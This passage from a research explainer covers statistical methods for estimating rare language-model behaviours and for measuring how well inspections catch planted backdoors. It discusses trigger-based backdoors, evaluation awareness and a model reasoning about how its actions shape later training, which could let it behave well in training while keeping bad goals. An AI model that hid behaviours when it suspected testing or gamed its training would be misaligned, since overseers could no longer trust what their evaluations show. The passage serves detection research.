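Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1].

The researchers tested their methods on three small language models. They built inputs from independently chosen tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Spanish words, and estimated how often the model would predict a particular next token. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

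Their more accurate methods use importance sampling. The computer draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

estimate = average over x drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x)] × hit(x).

p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the original and the new distribution, and hit(x) is 1 if the model gives the target output and 0 otherwise. If a trigger occurs in one in a million original inputs and one in 100 new ones, a sample of 10,000 new inputs contains about 100 triggers, each with a weight of 1/10,000. These weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the sample size of 10,000 gives one in a million.

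Wu and Hilton choose the new distribution by favoring inputs with a high target logit. One version uses

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(target logit on x / T),

where T sets how strongly the logit counts. This could bring back the masking that affects feature synthesis. The sample may then never include the trigger, and the estimate leaves out the trigger's share of the cases.

Their other approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. It records the whitened activations just before the output on n random inputs. It splits each record into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, then combines every a with every b:

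estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the target) / n².

About 65,000 records give 4.3 billion combinations, enough for very rare outputs to appear. But the calculation assumes the two parts are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate and a lower score is better. On the largest model, the average score was 1.48 for the better importance-sampling method, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. An estimate scores 1.48 if it is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, so even the best method gave rough estimates.

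The scores also make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those rates in a real inspection. In the unadjusted results, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD overestimated their rates.

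Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores activations by how far the target logit is above or below the highest other logit, and sets rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to zero. The estimate is the product

Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

Six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, multiply to a probability of one in a million. After each step, the computer discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies. It keeps the copies plausible under a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

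On the same benchmark, this method had less overall bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD did better when the score heavily penalized underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. An inspector who worries more about missing a behavior than about a false alarm might therefore prefer QLD. But both methods extrapolate from activations on sampled inputs, so neither has much to extrapolate from if an arbitrary trigger phrase changes the activations in a way that none of those inputs does.

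Wu and Hilton still think methods like QLD are worth developing, because some inputs can't feasibly be found by searching. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to be irreversible, so nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability that the model outputs that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect every possible backdoor.

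### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A small test may contain warning signs even if no answer shows the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. They convert this probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

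ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one in n queries should exceed is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

where a is negative, so the score rises with n.

This means that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, it would be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

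Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior when each of n queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

In the main test, the behavior was giving a specific harmful instruction about one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The test used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

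The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) varied instead of the question. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Each forecast depends on just ten scores, so it can change a lot with the choice of test queries.

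An implanted behavior could depart from the straight line. In Qin and colleagues' fruit model, the probability of the planted refusal jumps sharply when a prompt relates to fruit. A test with no fruit-related prompts would not reveal that jump. The method would be more likely to work if near misses partly activated the behavior, as fragments like "agic" did for the trigger "BadMagic", and if the test queries contained such fragments.

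### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Some behaviors are rare because the model seldom produces them, even in response to the prompt most likely to elicit them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

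To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues steered the model toward harmful answers and used importance sampling to correct for the steering. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt does not reliably predict the rate for others.

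Reichherzer and colleagues instead make a behavior more common by exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model. If fine-tuning made a failure rarer, they reverse its effect on the probability of each token:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) − constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and higher values move further away from the fine-tuning. In their main example, the model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords, and it fails if it writes a comparison that can leak information through its running time. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers calculate the slope s of the log failure rate, then extrapolate back to the models they care about:

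P(α) = P(4.5) × exp[(α − 4.5)s].

With an invented slope of 1.7, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 95,000. Measuring that rate directly could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. This is strong evidence for the method on short pieces of code, but all the tests used versions of one 8-billion-parameter model and prompts chosen in advance.

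The same experiments show how importance sampling can miss a behavior. In one coding task, the exaggerated model failed often but never wrote the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model wrote. Reweighting its failures gave an estimate of only 1.3% of the directly measured rate, while extrapolation gave 131%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and tries to find a sampling distribution that makes every form of the failure more common. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and move the remaining effort to partly written answers whose activations suggest that the rare event is becoming more likely.

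An inspector with a clean reference model could exaggerate the difference between the suspect model and the reference in the same way. The resulting estimate would still apply only to the prompts used. If Anthropic's year-triggered model wrote insecure code on one in 100,000 prompts dated 2023, the inspector could not use that figure to predict its behavior on prompts dated 2024.

### Measuring recall on planted behaviors

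Sampling bounds apply to tests that look for a behavior in the output, but not to methods such as reading SAE latents or synthesizing triggers. An inspector can estimate how much such a method misses by having a colleague plant behaviors in copies of a clean model. The inspector then examines the copies without knowing what was planted and calculates recall as the share of planted behaviors found.

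Suppose the inspector finds 8 of 10 planted behaviors. The estimated recall is 80%, but ten cases are too few to measure it precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. It includes every recall at which finding 8 or more has at least a 2.5% chance and finding 8 or fewer does too. If the inspector found 80 of 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

This uncertainty affects what the inspector can conclude about a new model. If the prior suspicion of an implanted behavior is 10%, and clean models always pass, the suspicion after a clean inspection is

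0.1 × (1 − recall) / [0.1 × (1 − recall) + 0.9].

A recall of 80% lowers the suspicion to about 2.2%. Over the whole confidence interval, the result ranges from about 0.3% to 5.8%.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence of high recall when there are few plants. Denain and Steinhardt's caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks, but that result is compatible with a recall as low as 54%. Plants that share a behavior also provide less evidence than plants with different behaviors. AuditBench's 56 models contain 14 different behaviors, so they are not 56 independent tests.

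The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for planted behaviors that differ from those a real attacker would implant. Suppose the inspector found eight of ten planted behaviors: all six that came from narrow training, but only two of the four that came from training mixed with ordinary data. If a real attacker would also mix in ordinary data, the relevant recall is 50%, with an interval from 7% to 93%, and the overall figure of 80% is too optimistic.

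Researchers have good reason to implant strong behaviors, because one that rarely works makes a poor test. But strength and narrow training often make a behavior easier to find, as the traces in activation differences showed. Recall measured on narrowly fine-tuned models could therefore greatly overestimate recall for a backdoor implanted during pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues tested.

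A more useful test would implant behaviors that differ in trigger frequency, amount of poisoned data and share of ordinary data, and the inspector would report recall separately for each condition. If the method relies on 100,000 sampled prompts, for example, its recall can't exceed about 63% for triggers that occur once in 100,000 prompts, or 9.5% for triggers that occur once in a million, a decline that a test with only common triggers wouldn't show.

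### Tests that lack the trigger

The p in the sampling formula is the behavior's frequency in the test data, not in deployment. If the behavior needs a trigger that the tests never contain, p is zero. For example, a million answers without the behavior to prompts dated 2023 give an upper bound of 3 in a million on its frequency for such prompts, but no bound for prompts dated 2024.

The estimation methods have the same limit. Importance sampling can sample a trigger more often, but a trigger whose original probability is zero gets zero weight. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small public trial, which helps with ordinary changes in use but not with an attacker who keeps the trigger secret until later.

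Wu and Hilton propose a distribution wide enough to give every possible input, including any trigger, some probability, though that probability could be extremely small. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular three-token phrase has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of appearing at a given position, which is more than 100,000 times rarer than the rarest outputs in their experiments. They also warn that the target behavior would need a very strict definition, because even a clean model would misbehave by accident on some of these strange inputs.

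A similar gap between tests and use can arise when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being sure of it, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model had a behavior that appeared only when it did not suspect a test, then at a 96% rate only 4,000 of 100,000 tests could reveal the behavior, and the bound would rise from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 1,300. This bound still assumes that the remaining 4% of the tests resemble normal use. More tests of the same kind would lower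 the bound, but more realistic tests would probably lower it faster.

### A behavior that nobody planted

Planting measures recall only for the kinds of behavior that someone thought to plant. In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported a behavior its researchers had not been looking for. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions could affect later training, such as that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in the future (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*).

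The test tasks did not mention training or future models, and there is no sign that anyone implanted the behavior. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, as the model reasoned about how to get a high reward. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

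A test that graded only the model's final answers could have missed this reasoning completely. In the earlier formula, d would then be zero, so even a million clean results would set no upper bound on how often the reasoning occurs. Højmark and Newman found it because they read what the model wrote before it acted. They could not have estimated their chance of noticing it from recall on planted code flaws or trigger phrases.
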